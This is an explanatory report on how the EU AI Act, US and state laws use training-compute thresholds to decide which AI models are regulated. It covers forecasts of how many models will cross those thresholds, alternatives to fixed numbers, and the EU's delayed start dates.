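Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, above which developers had to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. California, New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) targets catastrophic risks, such as a model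 contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Who may change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Commerce secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
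| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million a year for the main duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million a year for the main duties | Legislature | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million a year for the main duties | Legislature | Enacted; yearly audits start in January 2028 |

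In California, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a brief report on each model, according to a state Assembly analysis. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's original law instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The Illinois law largely follows the other two but adds a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois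 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government could still challenge all three laws, because a December 2025 executive order told agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### What legislators expected

None of these laws includes a growth rate or an expected number of models, but official explanations give some clues. In its questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk and that training one costs tens of millions of euros. It added that it may update the threshold to keep identifying the most advanced models.

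The act's recital 111 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to adjust the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same abilities with less computing power, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more developers can cross it. Legislators clearly expected the threshold to go out of date, but they didn't say whether it should rise or fall, or how fast.

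The Commission's estimate of a "handful" was soon too low. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, including companies in France, China and Saudi Arabia.

The American order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which only future models would reach. GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which was already above the EU's threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

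California's legislators also expected their definitions to need updating. Committee amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, according to PolicyRisk, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

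### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

If the computing power used to train the largest models grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years. At fivefold annual growth, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds therefore represents 1.43 years (about 17 months) of growth.

Fivefold growth a year fits the past fairly well. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4 took 23 months earlier, or almost exactly fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. If Grok-3 is the starting point, the 2030 models would use nearly 50,000 times the EU's threshold.

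The same change is visible in hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in 18 days. xAI's July 2024 cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass it in three days.

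Meanwhile, developers learn to achieve more with each operation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, work that needed 10^25 FLOP needs 10^25 / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later. Estimates of the actual rate run from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the difference between them compounds:

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
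|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^22 |

How a regulator should update a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. To keep covering only models near the frontier, the regulator would have to raise the threshold from 10^25 to about 1.25 × 10^27 after three years of fivefold annual growth. To keep covering every model as capable as the ones originally covered, it would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23. The two new thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

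Erben and colleagues recommend tracking the frontier and using the threshold to identify the 10–20 most advanced models. This fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It is less suited to concerns about a particular ability, such as helping novices make a virus, which is no less dangerous once smaller models have it. But a threshold low enough to cover those models would also cover many harmless ones. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

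### How many models will cross

For its projection, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then assumes that other models will be spread below that run much as they have been since 2010, with some adjustment for competition near the top. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will release and counts those above each threshold.

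The three scenarios below differ in investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models developers release each year, and how many of those are trained at close to the scale of the largest run. In the conservative scenario, the most expensive training cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion and developers release 68 notable models that year. The figures are $200 billion and 162 models in the median scenario, and $1 trillion and 310 models in the aggressive one. The number of models released affects the projected counts more than investment does. The middle columns are running totals, while the last column counts only models released in 2030.

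| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, more than 100 models also pass 10^27 by 2030. Even in the conservative scenario, a regulator would have several times as many models above 10^26 to oversee in 2030 as in 2027. All these figures are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because Epoch AI counts only models that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise notable. The true number could be four times as high.

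Projections for the EU's lower threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. An agency can't use a range that wide to decide how many staff to hire.

The counts so far are only a weak test of the forecasts. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be, which is close to the bottom of that range. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26. That is consistent with the median forecast of ten by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later, but the count stops too early to confirm it. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

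Forecasts also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI treats all versions built on the same training run as a single model. It has to infer the compute of many models from their test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can take on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Out-Law. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of models with systemic risk. Forecasters who want their projections scored should predict the length of that list, since it uses the law's own definition.

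### Better models from less training

The forecast that training compute will track risk is also in doubt. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, leading models have worked through long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. With 100 billion active parameters, it uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer, and about 10^16 if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. This extra computation can make the model much better at mathematics and programming, but it doesn't count towards training compute.

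Newer flagship models don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from improving the later stages of training than from enlarging the first stage. Both models probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a threshold set between their compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

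Erben and colleagues had similarly warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with additional training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but acknowledged that the link between compute and capabilities had weakened. GPT-5 is a partial sign of such reuse. It doesn't show that the link is permanently broken, since OpenAI's chief scientist still named computing power as a main cause of the company's progress in 2026.

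A third difficulty is deciding which operations to count. A large model can generate the training data for a small one, which may perform far better than expected from its own training compute. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to the finished model unless a clear rule excludes it. They also warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that fall just outside it.

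### The case for a cheap first filter

A crude measure can still be useful if it takes little effort and a better test follows. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The estimate is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For Llama 3.1, this is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives a figure only about 6% higher.

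Outsiders can also check the figure against the size of a developer's cluster without seeing the model. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold leaves out most universities and small companies, which would find it hardest to pay for evaluations.

The AI Act provides a remedy when its threshold covers a safe model or misses a dangerous one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers above the threshold can present evidence that their model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A poor threshold therefore mostly wastes time, provided the Commission has enough staff to notice a dangerous small model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute alone, so California can't designate a model below 10^26 operations.

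Critics object to relying on one number at all. A paper from CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that the AI Act originally judged AI systems by how people used them, and that legislators added compute thresholds only after ChatGPT appeared. It argues that the thresholds depart from the principle that the law should not depend on a particular technology. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones.

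These are good reasons not to use the threshold as the only test, but they don't show that a regulator would do better without one, because the regulator would still have to choose which of thousands of models to examine first.

### Who wants a higher number

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The French developer Mistral had an interest in this because, by Epoch AI's estimates, two of its models were above 10^25 FLOP but far below 10^26. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report* and has no such interest, also supported revising the threshold, so the case for revision doesn't depend on protecting European companies.

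Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, aiming to cover 10–20 models. Under Epoch AI's median projection, about 20 models would cross it in 2026 and another 50 in 2027, so it would have met that aim for about a year. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to any update.

### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

Capability tests measure danger more directly, and many companies' safety policies rely on them. The AI Act lets the Commission use them too. But they come after training, when a developer may already be using the model internally, and their results can be inconclusive. A regulator would also need to replace tests as models reach the maximum score. Some risks, such as bias, depend less on a model's abilities than on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre,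 proposes ways to measure a model's reach.

A revenue test is easy to check and exempts companies that could not afford the duties, but it also involves a growth forecast. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did for a time, could have a powerful model on the market for months before the main duties apply. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could avoid them indefinitely. New York's original test, $100 million spent on computing, would have covered that developer. Hochul's amendments replaced it with a revenue test, which made the law easier to follow alongside California's but created this gap.

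A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when xAI released Grok-3. Only six of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list reach that level. By 2030, the relative threshold would cover about 11 new models a year in the median scenario, which a small agency could manage.

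The drawback is that a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors do. If one company trained a model 20 times as large as any other, every other model would fall below the threshold without becoming safer. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest following the general trend in training compute instead, which would be steadier, but regulators would then rely on a growth forecast again.

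The remaining option is to let an agency change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in three months and more than double in six, so this procedure is fast enough if the Commission starts it in time. In California, the legislature would have to pass a new law.

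Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary but sets no date, whereas the Montreal Protocol set deadlines for reviewing its controls on ozone-depleting gases. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, which would at least require officials to explain any decision to leave the threshold unchanged. But frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan training runs a year ahead, because they need to know which rules will apply.

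### Start dates are forecasts too

When legislators set a law's start date, they predict that companies, regulators and the documents they rely on will be ready by then. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems depend on a system's purpose, such as choosing job applicants, rather than its training compute. Legislators set these duties to start in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

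Both dates proved too early. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline, and several countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission used its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, to propose a delay (Osborne Clarke, 2026). It argued that companies would face higher costs and legal uncertainty without standards and working authorities.

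| Duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before most of the duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay favored companies that had bet on it over those that had spent money early to meet the original date, so companies may take the next start date less seriously.

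This was a failure to forecast how institutions would behave. Predicting that a committee might take longer than planned to agree on standards did not require knowing how capable AI would be in 2026. But institutional and technological forecasts interact. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs will grow about 8.5-fold during a 16-month delay, so standards written for the systems of 2026 may need revision by the time companies have to follow them.

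The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. That would have reduced the need to predict when the standards would be finished. But companies help write those standards, and those wanting more time would have had a reason to work slowly. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but depend on another forecast of when the standards will be finished.

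The duties for general-purpose models kept their original schedule, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Illinois has made a similar bet, because its audit law will work from January 2028 only if enough qualified and independent auditors exist by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The state could forecast the number of qualified and independent auditors now and check the forecast each year, while there is still time to train more or change the date.
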